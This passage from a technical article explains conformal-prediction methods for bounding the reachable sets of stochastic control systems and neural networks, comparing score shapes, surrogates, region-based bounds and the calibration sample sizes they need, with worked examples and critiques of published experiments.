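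*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for a controller that plans several steps ahead. They estimate a mean and covariance for each time step from one part of the data, take the largest distance over the horizon as the trajectory's score, and calibrate on the rest. They chose this score partly because a mean and covariance take very little computation, whereas optimising one weight per time step means solving an optimisation problem that grows quickly with the number of samples. Their system is linear with known equations, so its errors come only from disturbances.

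Ellipsoids fit Gaussian errors closely. For two Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ and correlation 0.9, the 95% region has an area of 17.8σ² as an aligned box, 8.7σ² as a rotated box and 8.2σ² as an ellipse. With more components, the difference in volume between the ellipsoid and the box grows, but the ellipsoid gives much wider intervals for each component. For 12 independent errors, the 95% ellipsoid has about a tenth of the box's volume but extends 4.59σ from its center in each component, compared with 2.86σ for the box.

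An ellipsoid is also harder to add to the surrogate flowpipe. The sum has curved sides, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it, and it is not a star set. An engineer who only needs to check flat boundaries doesn't need the full sum. The ellipsoid extends R(p)√(aᵀΣa) from its centre in the direction of a unit vector a, and the engineer can add this distance to the surrogate flowpipe's extent in that direction. Vogel and colleagues use the same formula to move the boundaries of the permitted region inwards.

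To keep the result a star set, the engineer could enclose the ellipsoid in a box aligned with its axes. In 12 dimensions this multiplies the volume by about 3,070, so calibrating the rotated box directly is better.

### Fitted templates

The errors may form separate groups. For example, a car approaching a junction may turn left or right. If the surrogate predicts the average path, almost all its errors are large and lie on one side or the other. A single convex region that covers both groups must also include the empty space between them.

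Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, fit a separate shape to each cluster of errors. They estimate the error density from one part of the calibration data, lay a grid over the error space, and keep just enough of the densest cells to contain the required probability. They then cluster these cells and fit the smallest ellipsoid, convex hull or hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions) around each cluster. They combine the shapes into one score and calibrate it on the remaining data, so the guarantee holds even if the shapes fit badly.

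They tested the method on predicted vehicle positions at a 90% coverage target, using a circular region as the baseline. Convex hulls reduced the area by 68.92%, ellipsoids by 66.92% and hyperrectangles by 59.43%. All the regions reached the target coverage. The circle is a weak baseline for errors that fall into several groups, and the experiment does not show how much of the reduction comes from splitting the region and how much from the individual shapes.

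The grid limits the method to a few dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, a position in the plane needs 100 cells, but the quadcopter's 12 components need 10¹² at a single time step.

The amount of computation the Minkowski sum takes depends on the template. A hyperrectangle adds as many basis vectors as an ordinary error box. A star set can also represent a convex hull, with one inequality per face, but in 12 dimensions the number of faces can grow as the sixth power of the number of points. With several groups, the engineer has to add each template to the flowpipe separately and take the union. Two groups at each of 100 time steps would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for the whole trajectory, so in practice the engineer would have to treat each step separately or group whole trajectories.

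### Error sizes that depend on the start

A surrogate may predict well from the middle of the initial set and badly near its edge. To account for this, the engineer can train a second model to predict the size s_j(x(0)) > 0 of each error from the initial state, and use the score

R = max over j of |e_j|/s_j(x(0)).

With probability at least 1 − ε, every error then satisfies |e_j| ≤ s_j(x(0)) R(p). This margin is larger where the surrogate is less accurate.

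The Minkowski sum discards this advantage, because it adds the same error region to every prediction. The region has to be large enough for any start in the initial set, so its half-width in component j is

R(p) × max over x in the initial set of s_j(x).

The least accurate start therefore determines the margin everywhere. The result can even be wider than with an unscaled score.

For example, suppose x(0) is uniform on [1, 2] and a surrogate predicts 0.5x(0). Its error is uniform on [−0.02, 0.02] when x(0) < 1.5 and on [−0.1, 0.1] otherwise. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose the calibration set is large enough that the radius equals the true quantile.

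The plain score |e| gives a radius of 0.08, which covers every error from the lower half and 80% of those from the upper half. If the second model correctly predicts 0.02 and 0.1 for the two halves, the scaled score is uniform between 0 and 1, and its radius is 0.9. The margins are then 0.018 for the lower half and 0.09 for the upper half.

| | Inflated interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | [0.420, 1.080] | 0.660 |
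| Scaled score, whole initial set | [0.410, 1.090] | 0.680 |
| Scaled score, initial set cut at 1.5 | [0.482, 1.090] | 0.608 |

Cutting the initial set into parts P_i recovers the gain. For each part, the engineer computes a surrogate flowpipe S_i and an error region E_i with half-widths R(p) × max over P_i of s_j. A trajectory that starts in P_i with a score of at most R(p) lies in S_i ⊕ E_i, so the union of these sets contains a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε. All parts share one conformal radius, so a finer partition requires no extra calibration data and no union bound.

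The value used for the maximum of s_j over a part must be a guaranteed upper bound. If the size model is a network, the engineer has to propagate the part through it, and an approximate method may make the bound looser.

Exact star sets can avoid the maximum. If both networks use ReLU, the exact method divides the initial set into pieces on which the prediction and the error size are linear in the star's coefficients. The engineer can then give each component a new coefficient μ_j and require |μ_j| ≤ s_j R(p). These inequalities are also linear, so the result is still a star set. Its margin varies with the initial state within each piece.

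Another option is to calibrate each part separately. Each trajectory starts in only one part, so the engineer can use the full miscoverage level ε for every part. The guarantee is stronger because coverage is at least 1 − ε for starts in each part, not just on average over the initial set. However, separate calibration needs far more data. For ε = 0.0001, each part requires at least 9,999 calibration trajectories, so the 64 parts used for the quadcopter in 2024 would require at least 639,936.

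### Calibrating a vision system by region

Errors can also depend on the system's state. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, study this for a controller that relies on a camera. They know the equations of motion, so they need no surrogate for them. They use conformal prediction to bound the unknown error of the vision network and feed this bound into a sound reachability tool at every time step.

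Waite and colleagues divide the state space into M regions and calibrate a separate error bound for each. A trajectory's score for a region is its largest vision error while it is in that region. One trajectory can pass through all the regions, so the bounds must hold simultaneously. To ensure this, they give each region a miscoverage level of ε/M and apply the union bound. More regions let the bounds follow the error more closely, but each bound must then hold with a higher probability.

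Their test system is the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from 400 × 600-pixel greyscale images. They blurred these images to test the method under noise that was absent from the network's training data, and the vision error then varied strongly with position. They used 500 of 4,000 simulated trajectories to choose the regions, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. A genetic algorithm placed the region boundaries to give small error bounds where the car goes often or early in the run.

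The table gives the reachable set's maximum size over 90 steps, at 95% coverage. The time-based method, by Cleaveland and colleagues, assigns a weight to each time step.

| Error bounds | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 5 regions | 0.163 | 2,729 s |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
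| Time-based | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

Using seven regions almost halved the largest set compared with the time-based method, but the computation took five times as long. With two regions, the set was twice as large as with time-based bounds. Boundary placement also mattered, since seven regions of equal size gave 0.203.

Part of this advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with different numbers of trajectories for setting the time-based weights. With 200 trajectories instead of 100, the time-based method's largest set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177. With seven regions, the largest set was still smaller, at 0.115, and the total set size over all time steps fell from 5.508 to 4.360, but the computation took 256.0 hours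 instead of 48.4.

The gain almost disappeared on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser scans, where nine regions gave a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based result. The guaranteed distance from the walls was 20.95 centimetres, about one centimetre more than with time-based bounds. The region-based error bounds held for 97.5% of test trajectories, and Geng and colleagues attribute the excess over the 95% target to the union bound. Letting the miscoverage level differ between regions usually made the reachable sets slightly smaller.

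The long computing times come from branching. If a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool must follow each overlap separately with its own error bound. On the mountain car, these overlaps are the main reason computing times rose with the number of regions. On the racing car, most branches come from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right.

To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues merge similar ones into a single larger set. On the racing car with nine regions, raising the limit from 25 branches to 500 reduced the total area from 3.885 m² to 2.446 m² but increased the computation time from 49.3 hours to 335.8 hours.

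## How the surrogate's accuracy changes the width

A less accurate surrogate makes the flowpipe wider, but the guaranteed coverage stays the same as long as the engineer fixes the surrogate before calibration.

Suppose a surrogate predicts (0, 0) for every start of the one-state loop. The nine calibration draws then give a conformal radius of 0.91, so the interval for each component is [−0.91, 0.91]. Each interval is 1.82 wide, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the trained surrogate. A new score is within the radius with probability 82.0%, compared with 81.6% for the trained surrogate. These probabilities differ only because of the particular nine draws, and both average exactly 80% over all possible calibration sets.

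### Does model error reduce coverage?

With conformal inflation, coverage does not degrade with model error, provided that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) are therefore wrong about conformal inflation when, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, they criticise methods that use "learned surrogate models whose coverage degrades with model error". They cite Hashemi and colleagues among the surrogate-based approaches.

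In their experiment, they train a diffusion model on states of the system. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data. Its restoration error is larger for states unlike those it was trained on, so the error can serve as a nonconformity score. The estimated reachable set at each time step contains all states whose score is below a calibrated threshold.

The experiment used the Duffing oscillator, a two-dimensional system with chaotic motion, and varied the number of training trajectories. The measure of tightness was the area of overlap between the estimated set and a reference set, divided by the area of their union. A value of 1 means the sets are identical.

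| Training trajectories | Overlap with the reference set | Reachable states missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.329 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.605 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 0.803 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.887 | 0.08% |

The model trained on ten trajectories gave a set roughly 14 times too large, but that set missed no more states than the best model's. Huang and colleagues explain that coverage depends only on the calibration set. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate that predicts trajectories.

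Model error can reduce coverage only if the distribution changes after calibration, as when every flight of the one-state loop starts at 2.

### Bias and noise

Let y be a true trajectory, F(x(0)) the surrogate's prediction, and m(x(0)) the average of all trajectories that start at x(0). The prediction error has two parts:

y − F(x(0)) = [m(x(0)) − F(x(0))] + [y − m(x(0))].

The first bracket is the *bias*, which depends only on the initial state, so a better surrogate can remove it. The second is the *process noise*, which has mean zero for every initial state and cannot be predicted from it. The mean squared error in each component is therefore the mean squared bias plus the variance of the noise.

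In the one-state example, the trained surrogate has a bias of 0.05(x(0) − 1) in the first component and none in the second. The mean squared bias is 0.00083 and the variance of the noise w(0) is 0.0033, so bias accounts for a fifth of the first component's mean squared error.

A perfect surrogate would predict (0.5x(0), 0.25x(0)), so its only errors would be the noise terms w(0) and 0.5w(0) + w(1). For the nine draws, the scores would then be, in increasing order, 0.040, 0.050, 0.060, 0.065, 0.070, 0.080, 0.085, 0.090 and 0.105. The eighth is 0.090, so removing all the bias reduces the radius only from 0.105 to 0.090.

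The interval for x(1) widens from 0.66 to 0.68 and is now [0.41, 1.09]. The smaller radius reduces the width by 0.03, but the surrogate's true image grows from 0.45 to 0.50 because the old surrogate underestimated the effect of the initial state. The image for x(2) is unchanged, so the smaller radius narrows that interval from 0.46 to 0.43. With unlimited calibration data, the radii would be 0.103 and 0.094, and the interval for x(1) would still be wider with the perfect surrogate.

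The extra width covers states that the loop reaches from the upper end of the initial set. If every flight starts at 2, the probability of staying in the flowpipe is 87.4% with the perfect surrogate and 76.2% with the trained one.

Reducing bias has less and less effect as it becomes small compared with the noise. Suppose a single error has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a constant bias. The radius for 95% coverage is then:

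| Bias | Radius |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 3.64σ |
| σ | 2.65σ |
| 0.5σ | 2.18σ |
| 0 | 1.96σ |

An engineer with a simulator can measure the noise without training a surrogate, by running pairs of flights from the same start with different noise. Half the mean squared difference between the two flights is the noise variance. If the surrogate's mean squared error on new flights is already close to this value, further training can reduce it only slightly. In a noise-free loop, all the error is bias, so noise doesn't limit how far training can reduce it.

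### Why mean squared error is the wrong target

Most surrogates learn by minimising mean squared error, which averages over all flights and components. The conformal radius depends on a high quantile of the largest scaled error in each flight, so lowering the mean squared error can increase the radius.

Suppose surrogate A is wrong by 0.1 in every flight, while surrogate B is wrong by 0.02 in nine flights out of ten and by 0.3 in the tenth. B has the lower mean squared error, 0.0094 compared with 0.0100. But at 95% coverage the radius is 0.3 for B and 0.1 for A. At 80% coverage it is 0.02 for B and still 0.1 for A, so the better surrogate depends on the coverage level.

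For this reason, the 2024 training method of Hashemi and colleagues, which learns the weights ω_j together with the network, also learns an estimate q of the score's quantile. The first of its two losses, summed over the training trajectories in a batch, is

L₁ = Σ [(1 − ε) max(R_i − q, 0) + ε max(q − R_i, 0)].

Minimizing this loss sets q to the (1 − ε)-quantile of the scores. Raising q slightly increases the loss at a rate of ε for each score below q and decreases it at a rate of 1 − ε for each score above q. These changes cancel when a fraction ε of the scores lies above q. For the trained surrogate's nine scores and ε = 0.2, the loss is smallest at q = 0.105, which is also the conformal radius.

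The second loss, L₂ = q(ω₁ + … + ω_nK), is the sum of the radii described earlier. The total loss is cL₁ + L₂, where c is a large constant that keeps q close to the quantile. L₂ pushes q down, which leaves more scores above it. L₁ penalises those scores, so the network has to improve on the flights it predicts worst. At ε = 0.05, L₁ pulls down a score above q 19 times as strongly as it pushes up a score below q. Training can therefore give up some accuracy on easy flights to gain accuracy on difficult ones.

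If the second loss were q alone, training could push every score, and therefore q, towards zero by making the weights arbitrarily large. The second loss, L₂, instead multiplies q by the sum of the weights, so scaling all the weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

This protection works only while q follows the quantile. If q were zero and the weights kept growing, both losses would approach zero. A large c makes this unlikely in practice, and fixing the sum of the weights would rule it out. The guarantee would still hold even then, because calibration uses fresh trajectories.

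Training is harder when the miscoverage level ε is very small, because the network has very few examples of the tail to learn from. At ε = 0.0001, only about four of the quadcopter's 40,000 training flights have scores above the quantile.

### The periodic-system experiment

Hashemi and colleagues compared quantile training with mean squared error on the two-dimensional system with periodic motion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 acts on both components at every step. They trained two networks with layers [2, 20, 50, 90, 100] on 100,000 trajectories of 50 steps, split the initial set into 400 parts, and propagated each part through both networks. They chose 95% coverage.

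The quantile-trained network gave the tighter flowpipe. The paper also compares the errors directly by simulating 300,000 new trajectories and multiplying each one's score by the average weight. This gives the average half-width that an error region needs to contain that trajectory's errors. In histograms of these values, the 95% quantile is larger for the network trained on mean squared error. The paper plots the difference but doesn't give numbers for it.

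The experiment changed both the training loss and the weights. The quantile method learned its weights, while the squared-error method set them from the largest training error in each component. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better weights, which an engineer could also fit to the errors of a squared-error network. Fitting new weights for that network would separate the two effects.

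### Using no surrogate at all

The simplest alternative is to predict the same trajectory for every start. In the one-state example, this prediction is (0.75, 0.375), the midpoint of the true average trajectories. The scores of the nine draws are 0.18, 0.21, 0.03, 0.11, 0.05, 0.08, 0.115, 0.24 and 0.17, so the radius is 0.21. The resulting set is the square [0.54, 0.96] × [0.165, 0.585], with sides of 0.42.

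| | Constant prediction | Trained surrogate | Perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| Width for x(1) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Width for x(2) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| New trajectory inside | 80.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Same, if every flight starts at 2 | 30.0% | 76.2% | 87.4% |

The constant prediction has the largest radius but the narrowest intervals. Its square may leave out the extreme trajectories, most of which start near the ends of the initial set. A surrogate flowpipe, however, has to contain the predictions for every start, and inflation then adds a margin on both sides.

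A box has this advantage over any surrogate if only the width in each component matters. With enough calibration data for the surrogate's radius to equal the true quantile, the inflated flowpipe contains a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε, and so does the smallest box around it. An engineer who predicts that box's centre for every start and uses its half-widths as weights therefore gets a box that is no wider than it in any component. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the centre and weights from training data, so the best box may be hard to find.

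### When a surrogate is worth training

A surrogate helps when the shape of the set matters. Suppose the craft in the one-state example must descend between the first and second steps, so that x(1) − x(2) is positive. The square allows values of x(1) − x(2) from −0.045 to 0.795, because it includes points with a low first state and a high second one. The perfect surrogate predicts a descent of 0.25x(0), which lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and each error component can change it by at most 0.09. Its flowpipe therefore allows only values from 0.07 to 0.68, which are all positive, so it proves the requirement at the 80% level.

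The flowpipe also has a smaller area than the square (0.167 compared with 0.176), although it is wider in both components. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. If 1,200 components all depend mainly on six starting values, the trajectories lie near a six-dimensional surface, and most of any box around them is empty.

When there is only one requirement and it is known in advance, it is simpler to calibrate the quantity it constrains directly. In the example, the engineer could predict a constant descent and find its margin from the nine draws. A surrogate is more useful when there are many requirements or they are not yet known.

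An accurate surrogate also gives a narrower interval when the start is known. Once a sensor has measured x(0), the perfect surrogate's interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.09, or 0.18 wide, while the constant prediction's interval is still 0.42 wide. In both cases, the 80% guarantee is still an average over all starts.

### Boxes and surrogates for segmentation networks

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on image segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The problem has the same form as it does for control loops. The inputs are all allowed alterations of an image, and the outputs are the network's scores for every class at every pixel. One of the networks has about 8.3 million outputs.

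The baseline is a box from the earlier paper *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. Its centre is the average training output, and its weights are the largest training deviations from that average. A calibration set then fixes the box's size.

The surrogate method starts from the convex hull of the training outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. For each new input, it runs the original network and takes the point of the hull nearest to the output as the surrogate's prediction. The hull is therefore the surrogate's reachable set, and the method needs no propagation tool to compute it. Calibration bounds the distance between the network's output and the surrogate's prediction. For outputs with very many dimensions, the method first reduces the dimension with principal component analysis, and the calibrated error then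 includes whatever this step discards.

One experiment compared a box with a surrogate-based set on a network with 60 hidden layers, 784 inputs and two outputs. Both sets used 200,000 calibration samples and a miscoverage level of 0.0001, or 0.01%. Of a million new outputs, 0.0013% fell outside the box and 0.0012% outside the surrogate-based set. The surrogate-based set looks smaller in the plots, but the paper doesn't report the areas needed to measure the difference.

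On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the box and the surrogate gave about equal results, so Hashemi and colleagues used the box, which takes less computation. The results were likely similar because the final check uses only an interval for each output. It tests whether the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible scores of all the others. Using only intervals discards the shape of the surrogate-based set, which is its main advantage over a box.

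Their surrogate-based intervals can also be loose. On one street image from another dataset, the intervals were on average 1.9 times as wide as the range of a million sampled outputs. Only 0.0003% of the samples fell outside the intervals, although the guarantee allowed 0.1%.

Conformal boxes cannot represent relations between outputs, so they contain unused space. This explains their looseness in high dimensions better than the segmentation study's explanation. The study attributes the looseness to the large number of output distributions the guarantee must cover, but the rank rule gives the same coverage in any dimension.

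### Flexible shapes without a surrogate

Other methods fit a flexible shape directly to the sampled states. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) uses a polynomial that is low where samples are dense and high elsewhere. Let v(x) be the list of all products of state components up to a chosen degree d, and let M be the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the samples. The polynomial is

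v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x),

and the estimated reachable set contains all states for which it is below a threshold. For d = 1 it equals one plus the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the set is an ellipsoid. Higher degrees allow curved shapes and separate pieces.

The 2021 method set the threshold at the polynomial's highest value on the same samples used to construct it. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, argue that the method's probability guarantee ignores the polynomial's dependence on those samples. They instead calibrate the threshold on separate samples. This also lets them set it below the maximum, so one outlier need not enlarge the set.

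The split conformal rule needs far less data than the older bound. For two state components, degree four and a miscoverage level of 0.001, the older bound requires about 2.4 million samples. The split conformal rule requires at least 999 calibration samples, but its basic guarantee is weaker because it averages over calibration sets.

In one example, the initial set is a single square, but the reachable set is four separate squares. A continuous surrogate cannot reproduce this, because a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. Its flowpipe would have to include a region connecting the squares. The engineer could avoid this by dividing the initial set and training a surrogate for each part.

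Christoffel functions become impractical for whole trajectories. Even at degree two, a trajectory with 1,200 components gives 721,801 monomials, and the method must invert a matrix with that many rows and columns. Tebjou and colleagues treat only a single time step and note that their method does not extend easily to longer horizons.

The diffusion model of Huang and colleagues can handle more dimensions. On the Duffing oscillator, whose reachable set develops thin filaments separated by gaps, the diffusion model's overlap with the reference set was 0.887, compared with 0.381 for the Christoffel method. On two components of a six-dimensional quadcopter model, the overlap was 0.827, compared with 0.583 for the Christoffel method. Huang and colleagues also applied their model to a chemical reaction model with 8,192 state components, too many to measure the overlap on a grid.

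They did not compare the diffusion model with an inflated surrogate flowpipe, and the two results serve different purposes. The diffusion model can test whether a given state belongs to the set in 0.14 milliseconds on the oscillator. Proving that the set avoids an entire obstacle is harder, because testing individual points doesn't show whether the points between them belong to the set. With star sets, a linear program can check a flat-sided obstacle as a whole.

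The diffusion model's guarantee also applies to each time step separately. If at most 0.1% of states are outside the set at each of 300 steps, up to 30% of trajectories could leave it at some point. By contrast, the single score for a surrogate's errors bounds the probability that a trajectory leaves the set at any step.

### What structure can save

Liu and colleagues proved a worst-case sample requirement for geometric accuracy that grows exponentially with both the time horizon and the state dimension. It is proportional to e^(nΛT), where n is the state dimension, T is the horizon and Λ limits how fast nearby states can move apart. For a state with four components and Λ = 1 per second, one extra second multiplies the requirement by about 55.

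A surrogate can sometimes avoid this growth because it uses more information. The lower bound applies to methods that use only the final states. Its proof compares two possible initial sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place, and shows that the final states are rarely enough to tell which set is the true one. An engineer who trains a surrogate knows the initial set and which initial state produced each trajectory.

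For example, if a noise-free loop with 12 state components is known to be linear apart from a constant shift, 13 suitably chosen trajectories determine the map from starts to trajectories. The engineer can then compute the exact reachable set, including the parts reached from unsampled starts.

This saving depends on assuming linearity. Calibration can show that large departures from linearity are rare, but it cannot rule out a small region of starting states where the loop behaves differently. A neural surrogate makes weaker assumptions but usually needs more data.

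### Dividing the data between training and calibration

When the total number of trajectories is fixed, using more for calibration leaves fewer for training. Tebjou and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage error, which grows when the calibration set is too small, and tightness, which decreases when the training set is too small.

Published studies divide their data between training and calibration in different ways. Hashemi and colleagues used twice as many trajectories for training as for calibration on the quadcopter, and ten times as many on the periodic system. Huang and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The segmentation study used half as many samples for training as for calibration, typically 4,000 and 8,000. None of these papers tests whether dividing the same total differently would give a tighter set.

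Reserving the calibration set first makes sense because the miscoverage level determines its minimum size. The remaining trajectories can go to training until the surrogate's error approaches the noise level.

How soon that happens depends on the surrogate. In the one-state example, a straight line fitted to the first state has two coefficients. After N training trajectories, its mean squared error exceeds the noise variance by a fraction of about 2/N. With N = 100 the excess is 2%, so the typical error is only 1% larger. Further trajectories are then more useful for calibration, where they make the coverage more consistent. A large network may keep improving for much longer. The diffusion model's overlap rose by 0.198 between 10,000 and 100,000 training trajectories, and another 0.084 between 100,000 and a million.

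The engineer can test whether more training data would help by setting aside part of the training set and training the surrogate twice, once on half of the remainder and once on all of it. They should compare the two surrogates by the (1 − ε)-quantile of the score on the part set aside, because that quantile determines the radius. If doubling the data barely lowers the quantile, the extra data can be used for calibration instead. This test must not use the calibration set.

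The training inputs may follow any distribution, but the calibration inputs must follow the one the guarantee covers, as Hashemi and colleagues point out in the segmentation study. An engineer with 300 real test flights could therefore train the surrogate on thousands of simulated flights and keep all the real ones for calibration. Differences between the simulator and the real craft would add to the bias and widen the flowpipe, but the guarantee would still hold for real flights under the same conditions.

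Tebjou and colleagues also offer a version that does not split the data. They add each candidate state to the data, update the Christoffel polynomial, and rank the candidate's score among those of all the samples. This is practical because one extra state changes the matrix M by a single simple term. A neural surrogate has no comparable shortcut and would need to be retrained for every candidate.

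## How many calibration trajectories are needed

The conformal rule gives a finite radius only if the calibration set is large enough. A set of the minimum size ensures the chosen coverage only on average over many calibration sets. An engineer who calibrates once and wants to rely on the resulting flowpipe needs several times as many trajectories.

### The smallest set that gives a finite radius

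The rank p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ must not exceed L. This requires (L + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ L, or

L ≥ (1 − ε)/ε = 1/ε − 1.

If each component has a separate bound, ε/(nK) replaces ε, and the minimum number of calibration trajectories becomes nK/ε − 1. The table compares the two minimums for the quadcopter's 1,200 components.

| Miscoverage level ε | One joint score | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 11,999 |
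| 0.05 | 19 | 23,999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 119,999 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,199,999 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 11,999,999 |

For the car powertrain's 108,000 components, the joint score still needs only 19 trajectories at 95% coverage, while separate bounds would need 2,159,999.

For the quadcopter at ε = 0.0001, Hashemi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the joint score requires 10,000 trajectories and separate bounds require at least 24 million. The second figure is twice the exact minimum because it comes from the formula (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), where δ = 1 − ε/(nK) is the coverage that each component needs. The formula assumes that rounding up always adds a full 1, so the number of trajectories L must satisfy (L + 1)δ + 1 ≤ L. The joint score therefore reduces the minimum by a factor of 1,200, not 2,400.

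That still saves a lot of simulation time. For the 2023 paper, Hashemi and colleagues simulated 40,000 quadcopter flights of 50 steps each in 273 seconds. At that rate, 9,999 flights would take a little over a minute and 12 million would take about 23 hours.

### Rechecking the 2023 experiments

The factor of two also matters for the three experiments in the 2023 paper, which all used separate bounds. The table gives the requirements at ε = 0.01, the strictest level in the paper.

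| System | Components | Exact minimum | Minimum by the paper's formula | Trajectories used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 × 50 = 300 | 29,999 | 59,999 | 40,000 |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 50 = 600 | 59,999 | 119,999 | 40,000 |
| Laub–Loomis | 7 × 200 = 1,400 | 139,999 | 279,999 | 160,000 |

All three calibration sets are too small by the paper's own formula, but the cruise control and Laub–Loomis sets satisfy the exact condition.

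The quadcopter calibration set is too small for a 99% guarantee. As described, the rule calls for the 40,001st smallest of 40,000 errors, which does not exist. The engineer could use the largest error of each component instead. A new error then exceeds its radius with probability at most 1/40,001, and the union bound over 600 components gives 1.5%, so the experiment supports a guarantee of 98.5%. The paper also reports run times for miscoverage levels from 0.02 to 0.10, and 40,000 trajectories are enough for all of them.

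In the other two experiments, the exact rank equals L, so each radius is the largest error that its component had in any calibration flight. A single unusual flight can then widen the flowpipe. With the joint score, the engineer could have used the 400th largest score from the 40,000 cruise-control trajectories.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Once the engineer has drawn a calibration set, the radius is fixed. The *true miscoverage* is the probability that a new score exceeds that radius.

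If the scores have a continuous distribution, we can compute exactly how the true coverage varies between calibration sets. For each calibration score, the fraction of the score distribution that lies below it is uniform between 0 and 1. These fractions are independent, and the true coverage is the p-th smallest of them, so it has a Beta(p, L + 1 − p) distribution with mean p/(L + 1).

Let k = L + 1 − p, so that the radius is the k-th largest score. The true miscoverage exceeds a value m when fewer than k calibration scores come from the worst fraction m of the distribution. Hence

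Pr[true miscoverage > m] = Pr[B ≤ k − 1],

where B is the number of successes in L independent trials that each succeed with probability m.

For the nine draws of the one-state loop, k is 2 and the average coverage is 80%. The true coverage falls below 80% in 44% of such sets of nine and below 60% in 7%.

The quadcopter's 20,000 calibration flights at ε = 0.0001 also give k = 2. On average, two of these flights have scores in the worst 0.01% of the distribution. With probability 0.41, at most one does, and the true miscoverage is then above the target. The miscoverage is more than twice the target with probability 0.09 and more than three times with probability 0.02.

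The next table shows how these probabilities change with the size of the calibration set, still at ε = 0.0001.

| Calibration trajectories | Score used as radius | Standard deviation of true miscoverage | Probability of exceeding ε | Probability of exceeding 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | Largest | 100% of ε | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 20,000 | 2nd largest | 71% of ε | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 99,999 | 10th largest | 32% of ε | 0.46 | 0.005 |
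| 999,999 | 100th largest | 10% of ε | 0.49 | Negligible |

With more calibration trajectories, the miscoverage rate rarely exceeds ε by much, but the probability that it exceeds ε at all rises towards one half. The calibration rule sets the average miscoverage rate to approximately ε, so as the distribution narrows around ε, about half of it remains above ε.

Hashemi and colleagues mention the Beta distribution in a footnote to the 2024 paper and argue that 10,000 calibration trajectories give tight guarantees for any ε, because the variance of the coverage is at most 0.000025. That corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.005, which is small at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.0001 it is 50 times the miscoverage level, so the bound is almost no help in judging whether the flowpipe meets its target. The actual standard deviation there is much smaller, about 0.0001, but still as large as ε. Over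 a million flights, that could mean 200 that leave the flowpipe instead of 100.

The quadcopter radius probably turned out well. In a test on 300,000 new flights, 99.99% of the scores were within it. Because that percentage is rounded, the number of scores outside could be anywhere from 15 to 45, and the target permits 30. This evidence comes from the test flights, which outnumbered the calibration flights 15 to one.

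### Adding a confidence level

A stronger guarantee limits how often calibration may produce a bad radius. The engineer chooses a second small probability β and requires the true miscoverage to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set. Such guarantees are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The formula above shows which scores the engineer may use. The k-th largest is allowed if

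Pr[B ≤ k − 1] ≤ β,

where B now counts successes in L trials with probability ε.

The smallest possible calibration set uses the largest score, so k = 1. The condition is then (1 − ε)^L ≤ β, which means that the probability of drawing no score from the worst fraction ε is at most β. Solving for L gives

L ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε), or roughly (1/ε) ln(1/β).

| ε | Average guarantee only | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
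|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

A confidence of 95% requires about three times the basic minimum number of trajectories, and 99.9% requires about seven times. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trajectories because the number required depends on β only through its logarithm, whereas reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many.

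Simulating 69,075 flights takes about eight minutes at the speed of the 2023 quadcopter experiment. Flying them for real, at five seconds each, would take 96 hours. An engineer with 300 real flights can guarantee 99% coverage with 95% confidence, but nothing close to 99.99%.

The confidence guarantee makes a slightly stronger assumption than the average guarantee, which needs only exchangeable scores. The binomial formula needs independent scores from a single distribution, which separate simulator runs provide.

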